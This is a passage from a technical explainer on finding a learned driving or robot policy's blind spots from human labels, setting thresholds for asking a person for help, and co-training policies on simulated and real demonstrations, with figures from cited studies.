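| Optimal | Suboptimal | 0.388 | 0.333 | 0.332 |
| Varied | Suboptimal | 0.944 | 0.481 | 0.295 |

With an undertrained policy and a perfect player, many safe situations never receive the label "acceptable", because the policy always chooses the second-best action in them. Dawid-Skene cannot identify these situations as safe, so it overestimates the share of blind spots. The F1-score nevertheless rises from 0.134 to 0.333, because the cut-off now flags more situations, including more of the real blind spots.

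Varied demonstrations had the opposite effect on α. Dawid-Skene sorted the situations well but underestimated how many were blind spots, so the cut-off was too high and the system asked for help too rarely. The researchers used the area under the ROC curve to judge the scores without the cut-off. This is the probability that a randomly chosen blind spot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe situation. Guessing gives 0.5, optimal demonstrations gave 0.6, and varied demonstrations gave 0.96, which means the classifier put the situations in nearly the right order.

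To solve this, they collected a third of the labels from optimal demonstrations, which give a cautious estimate of α, and the rest from varied ones, which sort the situations better. Real drivers probably would not supply useful variety, because people have consistent habits, whereas the simulated human varied at random everywhere. A driver who always changes lanes beside small red cars produces a cluster of mismatches in one safe situation, the same pattern that originally misled the method. Pooling several drivers with different habits might come closer to the random case.

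### Ten labels from one drive

The formula multiplies the probabilities of the labels, which assumes that the labels are independent given the situation's true status. This assumption fails for labels from a single drive. If the car makes ten records while the same van is alongside, the tenth record adds almost no information to the first.

The error can be very large. In the restricted version for corrections, with α at 20% and β at 10%, ten drives past ordinary vans with one record each give an 8% probability of a blind spot. With ten records per drive, there are 100 acceptable labels and the probability falls below one in 100,000, although the car has still met only ten vans. The same error affects false alarms. With σ at 1%, one mismatch in an unreviewed demonstration gives a probability of 71%. If the driver swings wide around one van for a second and the car records ten mismatches,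 the calculated probability rises to almost 100%.

A standard correction estimates how many independent labels a set of n related ones is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the average correlation between them. Ten records with a correlation of 0.9 are worth 1.1 labels. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) traces this idea of an effective sample size to work by Kish in 1965.

Recent evidence on correlated labels comes mostly from panels of AI models that grade text. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error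 rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

Better aggregation hardly helped, since Dawid-Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap across four datasets, even with access to the correct answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that adding judges trained from a second random seed raised that figure by only 0.11. A panel of models judging one item differs from a car recording one van repeatedly, but in both cases it is a mistake to count correlated judgments as independent.

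It is also possible to model the dependence. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a term for every pair of judges, so that the evidence for one answer becomes

b₀ + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ bⱼₖJⱼJₖ

where Jⱼ is judge j's vote, 0 or 1, and the second sum runs over pairs. If two judges tend to make the same mistake, their pair term can discount their agreement. With six AI judges, accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.90 on judging relevance, from 0.72 to 0.79 on toxicity and from 0.61 to 0.68 on summaries, compared with a weighted vote that assumes independence. The team also constructed a three-judge example in which assuming independence gives the wrong answer with near certainty, even though every judge's individual error rate is correct.

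One of the paper's theoretical results may be relevant to driving. It covers a case in which each judge's votes split in the same proportion whatever the true class, but the judges agree with one another much more in one class than in the other. A method that assumes independence gets no information from such votes, while one that uses agreement becomes almost perfect as judges are added. An encounter with an ambulance may produce a similar pattern, because every record of it is unacceptable, whereas a driver's small differences in steering are scattered over many drives. The two could have the same total but quite different clustering. The published method can't use this directly because it requires the same judges to vote on every item, and a driving log has no fixed set of judges.

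Balasubramanian and colleagues recommend checking for correlations that remain after allowing for the estimated true label. In a driving log, engineers can check whether two labels for the same perceived situation agree more often when they come from the same drive than from different drives. If they do, the simplest remedy is to count each encounter once, as unacceptable if the supervisor took over at any point and acceptable otherwise. The individual records should stay in the log because the classifier needs data on where in the encounter the trouble began. Separate drives can also be related if the same person always takes the same route at the same hour, and the only remedy is to collect labels on other routes and from other people.

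## Deciding when the system should ask for help

While driving, the system computes a blind-spot score for each situation it perceives. It follows the policy it learned in simulation unless the score exceeds a threshold, in which case it asks a person for the right action, carries that action out and then returns to the policy. Lowering the threshold prevents more mistakes but leads to more unnecessary questions.

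### When a question is worth asking

Let p be the probability that the policy's action is wrong, C the cost of a mistake and c the cost of asking. Following the policy costs pC on average. If the person always answers correctly, asking costs c, so it pays to ask when

pC > c, or p > c / C.

If a mistake carries a penalty of 100 and a question carries a penalty of 1, the car should ask when the chance of a mistake is above 1%. At a 5% chance, the average penalty for driving on is 5, so the car should ask. At a 0.5% chance, the average penalty is 0.5, so the car should drive on without asking.

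The p in this rule is the chance that the action is wrong in a given encounter. It can be lower than the probability of a blind spot, because an action that is wrong in at least one real situation counts as a blind spot even if most encounters go well. If b is the probability of a blind spot and β is the share of encounters in a blind spot where the action is wrong, then p = bβ. In the earlier example with corrections, β was 10%, and ten acceptable labels left b at about 8%. That makes p about 0.8%, just low enough for the car to drive on. Using 8% as p would make the car ask every time. After a single unacceptable label, b is 1 and p is 10%, so the car should ask.

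People make mistakes too. If the person is wrong with probability h, the expected loss from asking is c + hC, and the threshold rises to h + c / C. With h at 2% and c / C at 1%, the car should ask only when its own chance of being wrong is above 3%. This is the earlier hand-over rule for two fallible parties, with c / C added for asking.

Mistakes also do more harm in some decisions than in others. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends calibrating such decisions separately. A car could ask for help at a much lower level of uncertainty at highway speed than in a car park.

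In their 2020 study, Ramakrishnan and colleagues set the threshold to match the estimated share of blind spots, so it would be the same whether a mistake lost 2 points or 100,000. They left the trade-off between mistakes and questions to future work, but noted that engineers could choose a different threshold where mistakes are worse than questions.

### What asking earned in Flappy Bird

The researchers let the system play while a simulated human was available to answer its questions, and compared it with one system that always asked and another that never did.

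| Source of the blind-spot labels | Lenient judge: reward | Lenient judge: questions | Strict judge: reward | Strict judge: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, always asks | 12.66 | 100% | 12.69 | 100% |
| Corrections | −125.44 | 14% | −147.21 | 21% |
| Plain demonstrations | −186.46 | 23% | −197.84 | 20% |
| Reviewed demonstrations | −373.46 | 5% | −151.15 | 25% |
| None, never asks | −316.17 | 0% | −318.77 | 0% |

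Under the lenient judge, corrections closed 58% of the gap between never asking for help and always asking, while the system asked at only 14% of moments. With plain demonstrations, the system closed 39% of the gap and asked more often.

Always asking scores highest because the reward doesn't penalize questions. Suppose all games are equally long and asking at every moment of a game carries a penalty of k points. Always asking then scores 12.66 − k, while the system trained on corrections scores −125.44 − 0.14k. The system trained on corrections does better than always asking once k exceeds about 161, and better than never asking until k reaches about 1,360. Training on plain demonstrations does worse than training on corrections whatever the penalty.

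### Why removing false alarms made things worse

Under the lenient judge, the system did worse with reviewed demonstrations than if it had never asked for help. As in Catcher, the review removed false alarms that had been keeping the system away from danger. At a copper pipe, the lenient judge accepts the policy's first actions because they are not yet dangerous, so the system stops asking for help there. The bird then climbs into the region where it loses 100 points and the system has no labels.

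The false alarms were useful only because the system lacked real ones. Suppose a policy takes five steps towards a danger, and only the fifth is unacceptable. A system that recognises the danger at the fifth step can wait until then to ask, but one with no labels for that step has to ask earlier. Asking early is still worthwhile if a question carries a penalty of 1 and the mistake it avoids carries a penalty of 100. The review removed the early question without adding a later one. It did no such damage under the strict judge, because a strict reviewer would have confirmed the early mismatches as errors.

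The cost rule can fail in the same way if p covers only the next action, so p must also include the chance that an acceptable action leads to a state where the system needs help but will not ask for it.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues do not explain why the result was even worse than never asking. A few well-timed answers may have kept the bird in the air longer, giving it more time to collect penalties.

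### How a better classifier can earn less

The varied demonstrations greatly raised the F1-score in Catcher, but they lowered the reward from 44.9 to −9.7. With them, the system asked for help only 15.4% of the time, compared with 28.8% with optimal demonstrations, because it underestimated the share of blind spots and so set its threshold too high.

The reward fell as the number of labels grew, because Dawid-Skene assigned higher confidence to an estimate that was too low. The highest reward in these tests, 53.9, came from an undertrained policy with optimal demonstrations, where the system asked for help 51.2% of the time.

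F1 gives no extra weight to a missed blind spot, however large the penalty for missing it. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 situations are blind spots and the policy's action is wrong in all of them. As before, the penalty is 100 for a mistake and 1 for a question.

| Classifier | Situations marked | Blind spots found | F1-score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 300 | 45 | 0.26 | 300 + 5 × 100 = 800 |
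| Precise | 30 | 30 | 0.75 | 30 + 20 × 100 = 2,030 |

The precise classifier has almost three times the F1-score, but it is the better choice only if a mistake is less than 18 times as bad as asking a question.

Varied demonstrations are still useful, because the classifier ranks the situations well and engineers can lower the threshold. When the researchers supplied the true share of blind spots, varied demonstrations led to a much higher reward than optimal ones. Engineers wouldn't know that share in practice, but the mixture of optimal and varied demonstrations described earlier also led to a much higher reward than varied demonstrations alone.

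Engineers could instead set the threshold from the costs, but the forest's scores need converting first, since half of its training examples were blind spots. If the forest's scores are calibrated on that balanced data and the real share of blind spots is α, a score of s corresponds to a probability of

sα / (sα + (1 − s)(1 − α)).

When α is 5%, a score of 0.5 means a 5% probability. Underestimating α would still make the system ask for help too rarely, so the cost rule depends on a good estimate of α.

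### Carrying unacceptable labels forward

The first repair is to copy every unacceptable label a few steps forward, to the situations that the policy would probably have reached according to the corrections data. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used the same repair for corrections.

This can work even though the person always steers the system away from bad fruit. The system cannot tell bad fruit from good, and nobody stops it from moving underneath good fruit, so its data still show where the policy would have gone. Similarly, data from a car passing ordinary vans without incident show how an encounter with a large white vehicle usually continues. If there is very little real data, the researchers suggest estimating the steps from the simulator.

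In Flappy Bird, the system trained on the original corrections asked for help about 15% of the time but earned much less reward than one that always asked. Carrying labels forward brought the reward closer to the best possible.

The copied labels may be wrong. If the ambulance overtakes the car and disappears, a label copied too far ahead would mark an empty road as a blind spot. The researchers accept a few such errors because they only make the system more cautious. They also suggest weakening the label with each step so that it could be copied further.

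A more recent method shows how quickly such labels become unreliable. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), the supervisor sees a forecast of where a simulated car is heading. If the supervisor takes over, the program records the supervisor's action as better than the policy's, both at that moment and in the next L forecast situations. It uses these records to train the policy itself, not to map its blind spots.

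The success rate rose as L went from 2 to 4 steps, then levelled off and fell. Four steps is only 0.4 seconds of driving. After that, the action the person took at the start is less likely to be the one they would choose. Cai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the policy's shortfall compared with the human is of the order

√(ε + δ₁) + δ₂

where ε is the training error, δ₁ measures how wrong the copied labels are and δ₂ measures how far the labelled situations differ from those the policy visits. A longer horizon raises δ₁ and lowers δ₂.

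With a real person supervising, the method reached a 76% success rate after 10,000 steps, 2,900 of them under human control. The best of the other methods reached 46% with 4,900 human-controlled steps. All of these tests took place in simulation.

### Adding corrections to existing demonstrations

The second repair, the short monitored session described earlier, raised the reward in both games and considerably improved the F1-score in visited situations in Catcher. Ramakrishnan and colleagues report these gains only as curves. The Catcher reward test also carried the corrections forward, so that reward gain is not due to the added session alone.

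The main risk is that the policy has to drive during the session, and a real supervisor may react too late to prevent a crash.

A session that is too short could also cause the same problem as reviewed demonstrations. Corrections add acceptable labels for the early part of an approach, which can cancel out useful false alarms. This is safe only if the session also produces unacceptable labels nearer the danger, or if the engineers carry labels forward.

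### Robots that ask when they are uncertain

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 uses the robot's uncertainty to decide when to ask for help. A common technique is conformal prediction, which uses cases with known answers to set a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit in similar new cases.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) applies it to a robot arm. The policy proposes ten movements, and a second program predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, describes the outcomes in words. A language model then gives a probability to each description and to "none of the above".

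The threshold comes from 80 calibration cases. For each one, the researchers find the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct option and subtract it from 1. They sort the 80 results and, for 85% coverage, take the 69th smallest as q. In use, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If one movement remains, the robot performs it. If several options remain, it asks the user what they meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the user to take over.

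On a task with a cup, people had to intervene for 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when they decided when to take over and 16% when disagreement between several neural networks triggered the request for help. The guarantee covers only cases like those used for calibration and assumes that the descriptions of the outcomes are accurate.

Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, set the threshold using the failure rate on whole tasks. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They run the robot with many candidate thresholds and keep those with strong evidence that the failure rate is below a set limit. Suppose the limit is 20% and the robot fails 10 of 100 runs. A robot with a true failure rate of 20% would fail 10 or fewer times only 0.6% of the time, so the threshold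 passes a test at the 1% level. Of the thresholds that pass, they choose the one that makes the robot ask the fewest questions. This avoids having to put a number on how bad a mistake is, but someone still has to choose the limit.

One model's success rate in simulation rose from 62.8% to 72.0% when it could ask an expert for help, though the expert was a program rather than a person. Asking equally often at random moments raised the rate to only 65.5%, so the timing of the requests mattered. The system still asked for help at 49% of its decisions.

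### Whether these methods catch confident errors

Adjusting the threshold for requesting help cannot fix an uncertainty score that ranks errors badly. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) used conformal prediction to limit missed requests for help to 20% on a real robot arm. When the system measured uncertainty by the spread of the model's action probabilities, it caught 82% of the moments when the robot needed help, but about two-thirds of its requests were unnecessary. A classifier trained on moment-by-moment human labels caught 78%, and only about a fifth of its requests were unnecessary. The classifier used the same kind of uncertainty data, but learned from the labels which patterns indicated that the robot needed help.

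Confidence can even be slightly misleading. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) tested whether a robot model's confidence in its actions separated failed attempts from successful ones. The area under the ROC curve was 0.45, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training the model on the outcomes of its attempts raised this to 0.73, but its average success rate fell from 58% to 55%. Predicting the outcome from the original model's internal state gave 0.64 without changing its behaviour.

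Other monitors look for signs beyond low confidence. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes one that detects erratic actions and separately uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress. The second check can catch a robot that is consistently doing the wrong thing, but only after it has started to fail. It would probably not help with the ambulance, because a car that drives past one is still making progress toward its destination.

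*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) proposes raising an alarm only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its actions are uncertain. This rule predicted 91% of failures in the paper's tests. Beside the ambulance, however, the car detects a familiar white vehicle and its uncertainty about continuing to drive is low, so the rule raises no alarm.

Calibration also becomes less reliable when conditions change. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested a failure detector on a real robot with new objects, clutter and different lighting. For one model, the detector's F1-score averaged 0.41 across a range of thresholds. Adding altered scenes and instructions to its training and calibration data raised the average to 0.54, but predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73. Engineers also have to think of the alterations in advance,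 and nobody had included ambulances in the original simulator.

These methods can therefore catch some confident errors, especially if they learn from outcomes or human labels, but only when the data contain some sign of the error. If the car receives the same input beside an ambulance as beside a van, the detector will give the same output for both. Human labels can still raise the detector's score for all large white vehicles, so that the car asks for help beside every one of them.

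A car could use both an uncertainty monitor and a blind-spot map, and ask for help when either gives a warning. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* suggests a similar rule for its own two signals where failures could endanger people. Such a rule causes more false alarms, which the cost rule can justify when a mistake would be serious enough.

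## Retraining on simulated and human data together

A car that asks for help beside every large white vehicle still has its old policy, and someone has to be available to answer. To make the car act correctly by itself, engineers have to change the policy. The most direct way is co-training, which means training one policy on the simulated data and the human demonstrations together. Simulated examples usually outnumber human ones many times over, so engineers have to decide how much weight to give each kind.

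### One loss with two parts

Imitation training adjusts a policy to reduce its loss, a measure of how far the policy's actions are from the recorded ones. Co-training minimises

L = w · L_real + (1 − w) · L_sim

where L_real is the average loss on the human demonstrations, L_sim is the average loss on the simulated data, and w is the share of the weight that goes to the real data. In practice, the program draws each training example from the real data with probability w. Some papers use the same formula but state the simulated share instead, so a ratio of 0.9 can mean opposite things. Here w always refers to the real share.

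The ratio w is the share of real demonstrations in the training mix, and it controls how often training repeats each example. If engineers pool 50 real and 2,000 simulated demonstrations without weighting, w is 50/2,050, or 2.4%, called the natural ratio. If they raise w to 50%, each real demonstration counts 40 times as much as each simulated one. This stops the simulated data from dominating, but the policy may memorise the quirks of those 50 real demonstrations.

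### Nine hundred against ten

Suppose the simulated data contain 900 moments with a large white vehicle alongside, and the action is "continue" every time. The human data contain 10 moments beside an ambulance, and the person pulls over every time. If the car perceives all 910 moments as the same situation, the policy that fits the data best pulls over with probability

wr / (wr + (1 − w)s)

where r is the fraction of the real data that falls in this perceived situation and s is the corresponding fraction of the simulated data. If the two sets contain nothing else, r and s are both 1 and the probability is simply w. Plain pooling then gives 10/910, or about 1%, and equal weighting gives 50%. If large white vehicles made up 20% of the real data but only 10% of the simulated data, equal weighting would give 67%.

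With 1% human data, the car nearly always chooses to continue beside an ambulance. With 50%, it chooses wrongly half the time beside both ambulances and ordinary vans. If the car always takes the more probable action, it never pulls over when the human share is below 50% and always does when the share is above 50%. If it instead draws a new action from its probabilities ten times a second, ten seconds beside a van would give the 1% policy about a 63% chance of starting to pull over at least once.

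Deleting the 900 simulated moments would not help, because the remaining data would teach the car to pull over beside every white van. The conflict disappears only when the input distinguishes the two vehicles, for example with a microphone that picks up the siren. The policy can then fit both sets of data, whatever the ratio between them.

The input also has to let the policy distinguish situations that call for different actions. A policy that can tell simulated images from real ones, but not ambulances from vans, can fit all 910 examples perfectly by pulling over beside every white vehicle on a real road. The human data therefore need to include ordinary vans as well as ambulances.

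### Averages that nobody recommended

Many policies learn steering and speed by minimising the squared error, so the best prediction for a perceived situation is the weighted average of the actions recorded for it. Suppose "continue" means staying in the centre of the lane at 100 km/h, and "pull over" means moving 3 metres to the right and slowing to 20 km/h. With equal weighting, the policy moves 1.5 metres to the right and drives at 60 km/h, an action that appears in neither the simulated nor the human data. This leaves the car straddling the edge of its lane in fast traffic.

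Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that such an average usually matches none of the valid ways of doing the task. Missing inputs can cause this, but so can differences in style and equally good choices. For example, if half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, averaging their steering sends the car straight into it.

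Diffusion policies avoid much of this problem. They start from random noise and remove it in small steps until an action remains, so the same input can lead to either of two distinct actions. However, Datres and colleagues show that a policy whose output changes smoothly with its random starting point cannot give much probability to many widely separated actions. It must either switch sharply between them or sometimes produce an action in between. Even a policy that always outputs a clear "continue" or "pull over" cannot reliably choose the right one if the car cannot detect the ambulance.

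The same researchers found few conflicting actions in standard simulated robot benchmarks, where policies trained on squared error remained competitive. A good score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a policy can handle conflicting data.

### Real data where they exist, simulated data elsewhere

In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) chose a task simple enough to test many mixtures of real and simulated data. A robot arm with two cameras pushes a T-shaped block across a table to a target position. A person steered the arm to record the real demonstrations, and a planning program generated the simulated ones. The team trained policies on 10, 50 or 150 real demonstrations combined with 500 or 2,000 simulated ones at several ratios, then ran each policy 20 times on the real arm.

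| Real demonstrations | Successes with real data only | Successes with the best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 50 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 150 | 20 of 20 | No improvement possible |

Picking the best mixture after the tests flatters co-training a little, but with 10 or 50 real demonstrations, every mixture beat real data alone.

To find out where a policy's actions came from, the researchers looked up the three training examples most similar to each short sequence of actions. The policy had been trained on 50 real and 500 simulated demonstrations. When it ran on the real arm, most of these examples were real, with some simulated ones in between. When it ran in the simulator, most were simulated. The researchers concluded that a co-trained policy mostly follows data from the environment it is running in and uses the other data to fill gaps.

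Real data made up 75% of that policy's training examples, which might explain the preference. But in a separate test that used a second simulator in place of the real world, only 2.4% of a policy's training examples came from the second simulator, and the policy still moved much more like the demonstrations recorded there.

If simulated data mainly fill gaps, they should help less once the gaps are full. Consistent with this, Wei and colleagues found that success levelled off as they added more simulated data. According to their fitted curves for the two-simulator test, doubling the simulated data cut the squared error of the predicted actions by about 18%, while doubling the data from the simulator that stood in for the real world cut it by about 33%.

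Where the policy has no human demonstrations, it falls back on the simulated data. This helps the car on an unfamiliar bend but is dangerous beside an ambulance, where the action in that data was always "continue".

### A recipe for more tasks

In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested co-training on six tasks, including putting objects in a sink, closing a cabinet door and pouring a ball from a cup. They recorded 50 real demonstrations per task on a robot arm and 20 per task on a humanoid. Some of the simulated data came from "digital cousins", scenes built to resemble the real task without copying it exactly. The rest came from existing simulations of other household tasks.

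| Training data | Average success |
|---|---|
| Real only | 45.3% |
| Real and existing simulations | 76.8% |
| Real and digital cousins | 81.1% |
| All three | 83.2% |

Using everything raised the average success rate by about 38 percentage points. Much of that gain came from the cabinet door task, where success rose from 10% to 100%. Without that task, the average gain is about 27 points. All the success rates are somewhat optimistic because the team reported each policy's best result from three points during training.

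Success depended heavily on the ratio of real to simulated data. The team generally used 10% real data for the arm and 1% for the humanoid. In a cup-moving test with 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations, the humanoid succeeded most often, 95% of the time, with 1% real data. An equal mix did worse, and reducing the real share to 0.5% or 0.1% lowered success to as little as 60%.

The simulated camera also had to be in roughly the right place. With the simulator's default camera view, success on the cup task fell from 95% to 70%. The policy reached 95% even though the simulator did not reproduce the real camera's fisheye lens, so the two views did not have to match exactly.

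Another test supports the idea that simulated data fill gaps. Maddukuri and colleagues removed all real demonstrations in which the object started in the middle of the work area, then tested the policies with the object starting there. The humanoid succeeded 43% of the time when trained on only the remaining real data and 100% of the time when simulated data covered the middle.

Training on both sources can also work better than training on either alone. In Dong, Luo and colleagues' *HyperSim* (2026), a humanoid picked objects out of a deep bin. A pre-trained robot model succeeded in 75% of 20 trials after training on simulated data, 70% after training on 35 human demonstrations, and 95% after training on both.

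### Similar enough to share, different enough to adapt

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, explain when mixing helps and when it does harm. They prove that, under squared error, the best co-trained prediction is a weighted average:

f(o) = [w · r(o) · f_real(o) + (1 − w) · s(o) · f_sim(o)] / [w · r(o) + (1 − w) · s(o)]

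Here f_real(o) and f_sim(o) are the best predictions from each data set alone, and r(o) and s(o) measure how common inputs like o are in each set. This is the formula from the 900-to-10 example, with actions in place of counts. In a diffusion policy, the averaging applies to each step of noise removal, so the final action can still match one of the two sources.

A neural network first turns each image into a list of numbers, called its features. An image is "like o" if its features are similar to o's.

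| Features of simulated and real images | Effect on a real input |
|---|---|
| Far apart | s(o) is close to zero, so the simulated data contribute nothing |
| Close but distinguishable | Simulated data help, while real data have the most influence |
| Overlapping | The policy mixes the two actions or picks between them at random |

The first test used an artificial problem with about 30 real examples and 3,000 simulated ones. How the features were arranged explained about half of the variation in error, while the ratio of real to simulated data explained about a fifth. Changing the ratio could not make up for features that were far apart or overlapping.

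The researchers then trained robots to fit a nut onto a peg, hang up a mug and put a mug away. In most settings, policies whose simulated and real features were closer together succeeded more often, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8. A small classifier could still tell simulated from real inputs almost perfectly. When the researchers pushed the features apart in a two-simulator test, average success fell from 52% to 47%.

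The pattern sometimes reversed when the two worlds looked alike but had different physics. Closer features then went with lower success, because the same image required different movements in each world. Wei and colleagues had similarly found that removing the visual differences between two simulators with different physics lowered success, and that adding a label identifying the simulator restored it. When the physics were identical, removing the visual differences helped.

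A simulated van and a real van should therefore have similar features, so that the car can learn how to drive past real vans from thousands of simulated encounters. But a simulated van and a real ambulance need distinguishable features. In the ambulance example, their features overlap, and adding a "real world" label does not separate them because both vans and ambulances appear in the real world.

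### Aligning the two by optimal transport

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training*, bring the features together deliberately. Their method uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two sets of points at the lowest total cost. The cost of matching simulated moment i with real moment j is

a · (distance between their image features) + b · (distance between the robot's poses)

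where a and b are chosen weights. The program finds the cheapest matching, then adjusts the features to make it cheaper still. Images in which the robot has the same pose therefore end up with similar features. Simulated data cover many situations that nobody demonstrated, so the team used an "unbalanced" version that can leave moments without a good partner largely unmatched. They also built each training batch from pairs of demonstrations with similar movements.

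The method helped most in real conditions that only the simulated data covered, such as new starting positions or textures. With camera images as input, average success in these conditions was 40%, compared with 10% for plain co-training and zero for real data alone. With 3D point clouds, it was 67%, compared with 50%. The researchers address only visual differences and leave differences in dynamics to future work.

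This kind of matching could make the ambulance problem worse. When an ambulance first appears, the car's position and speed are the same as beside a simulated van, so the program may match the two moments and make their features more alike. Cheng and colleagues first considered comparing actions, but switched to poses because actions can differ between the simulator and the real robot for reasons unrelated to the task. For the car, comparing actions would be safer, since the program would be penalized for matching "pull over" with "continue".

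Lei and colleagues compared several methods on their three real tasks, with 30 trials per task. The totals below use each method's best ratio on each task.

| Method | Successes in 90 trials |
|---|---|
| Real data only | 25 |
| Plain co-training | 46 |
| Optimal transport | 43 |
| Training features that hide which world an image came from | 43 |
| Adding a label for simulated or real | 46 |
| Hiding the difference in the features and adding the label | 56 |
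| The same, blended with a prediction made without the label | 63 |

The combined method represents what simulation and the real world share in its features and uses the label to indicate what differs. Optimal transport did no better than plain co-training in this study, but the version tested left out the step that pairs similar demonstrations. Cheng and colleagues also saw their largest gains in conditions without real demonstrations, so the two studies don't necessarily contradict each other.

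### Which simulated behaviour has to match reality

If a policy falls back on simulated behaviour, that behaviour has to work on the real robot. Liu, Kim and colleagues tested which parts of the simulation need to be accurate in *Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026). Their robot picks objects off a moving conveyor belt with a human-like hand and sorts them by colour. "World grounding" means matching the simulator's cameras, layout and robot controls to the real system. "Behaviour grounding" means generating the simulated movements from human demonstrations instead of with a motion planner.

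The team combined 100 real demonstrations with about 1,500 simulated ones and ran each policy 50 times on the real robot. About half of the trials involved conditions missing from the real demonstrations, such as red lighting or a faster belt.

| Added simulated data | Policy trained from scratch | Pre-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 56% |
| Neither world nor behaviour matched | 58% | 80% |
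| Behaviour matched | 68% | Not tested |
| World matched | 76% | Not tested |
| Both matched | 86% | 90% |

For the policy trained from scratch, matching the simulated world to the real one added an average of 18 points, and matching the behaviour added 10. The pre-trained model reached 90% with 100 real demonstrations and the fully matched simulated data, compared with 82% with 1,000 real demonstrations alone. Many of the confidence intervals overlap, so Liu and colleagues treat the differences as trends.

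They also saw robots switch from human-like to simulator-like movement during a single attempt. One robot approached an object as a person would and missed it. It then accelerated backwards along the belt, caught the object and completed the pick. The recovery probably came from the simulated data, because the team had discarded failed human attempts and the motion was as fast and direct as the planner's.

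Switching sometimes ended in failure, with some robots picking up an object and then not letting go or drifting past the bin. This happened mainly when the simulated data matched neither the real world nor the behaviour in the human demonstrations. To make switching easier to see, the researchers trained another policy with only 10 real demonstrations and unmatched simulated data. In one run, it gripped the object between two fingers, as the planner did, and never released it.

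These observations are suggestive, but it is hard to prove where a movement came from. Liu and colleagues tried to trace movements by comparing them with the recorded actions, but when a policy was trained only on real data, its movements sometimes looked closer to the simulated data. This is also a reason for caution about the similar-example analysis in the pushing study, although that analysis compared images as well as actions.

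A driving simulator could pass both tests, with accurate cameras and tyres and human-like driving, and still have no ambulances. Matching makes the "continue" manoeuvre smooth and realistic, but does not ensure that continuing is the right choice.

### Demonstrations are not corrections

Most of these studies used demonstrations rather than corrections, so their ratios and gains may not carry over to corrections. If engineers don't include ordinary demonstrations as well, the real data recorded beside white vehicles may show only people pulling over, as in HG-DAgger's log. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections tend to be worse examples to copy than their demonstrations.

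The loss also requires an action to imitate. Labeling "continue" as unacceptable does not provide one unless the log also records what the person did instead. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) similarly notes that co-training by imitation cannot use reward feedback, and adds reinforcement learning to do so.

### Choosing the ratio

Lei and colleagues suggest a range to search for the share of real demonstrations in training. With N real and M simulated demonstrations, the lower end is the natural ratio, N/(N + M). The upper end is √(N/M) if there are more than five times as many simulated demonstrations as real ones; otherwise, 50% is a practical upper limit. For 100 real and 1,500 simulated demonstrations, the range is about 6% to 26%. Both ends should be higher if the simulator differs greatly from reality.

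The range is only a starting point. For the humanoid's cup task, it would be about 2% to 14%, but 1% worked best. Wei and colleagues examined several policies trained with 75% real data, far above the range for their data. Engineers should try several values, including one or two outside the range, and compare them in real trials. They should also train one policy on real data alone and one on simulated data alone.

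Engineers could avoid choosing a ratio by training in simulation first and then continuing on real data. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a robot arm learned to move a chess king from 128 human demonstrations. It succeeded in 18 of 25 trials with simulated training beforehand and in 2 of 25 without it. However, in a simulated comparison by Lei and colleagues, co-training did better than this two-stage approach on all three tasks. On the nut task, co-training succeeded 92.5% of the time and the two-stage approach 77%. The second stage is also the same as setting w to 1, so its real data must include ordinary vans.

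### Signs that simulated data are doing harm

The clearest sign that training data conflict is that a policy does better without some of them. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid trained on 100 real and 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded in 55% of trials on one task, a lower rate than with 800 simulated demonstrations alone. Comparing the mixed-data policy only with one trained on real data would not have revealed this. The cause was probably a remaining visual difference between simulation and reality, so the remedy would be better images rather than less simulation.

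Sometimes only part of the simulated data is harmful. In *TUCO*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimate whether giving each simulated demonstration more weight would make the policy more or less likely to reproduce successes recorded on the real robot. They keep demonstrations that help and aren't redundant. On three real tasks, training on this selection beat training on the full set by 65, 35 and 80 percentage points. It also beat training on a random selection of the same size, so the improvement did not come just from using fewer demonstrations. However, the method would not protect the car from the ambulance if the recorded successes contained only ordinary vans.

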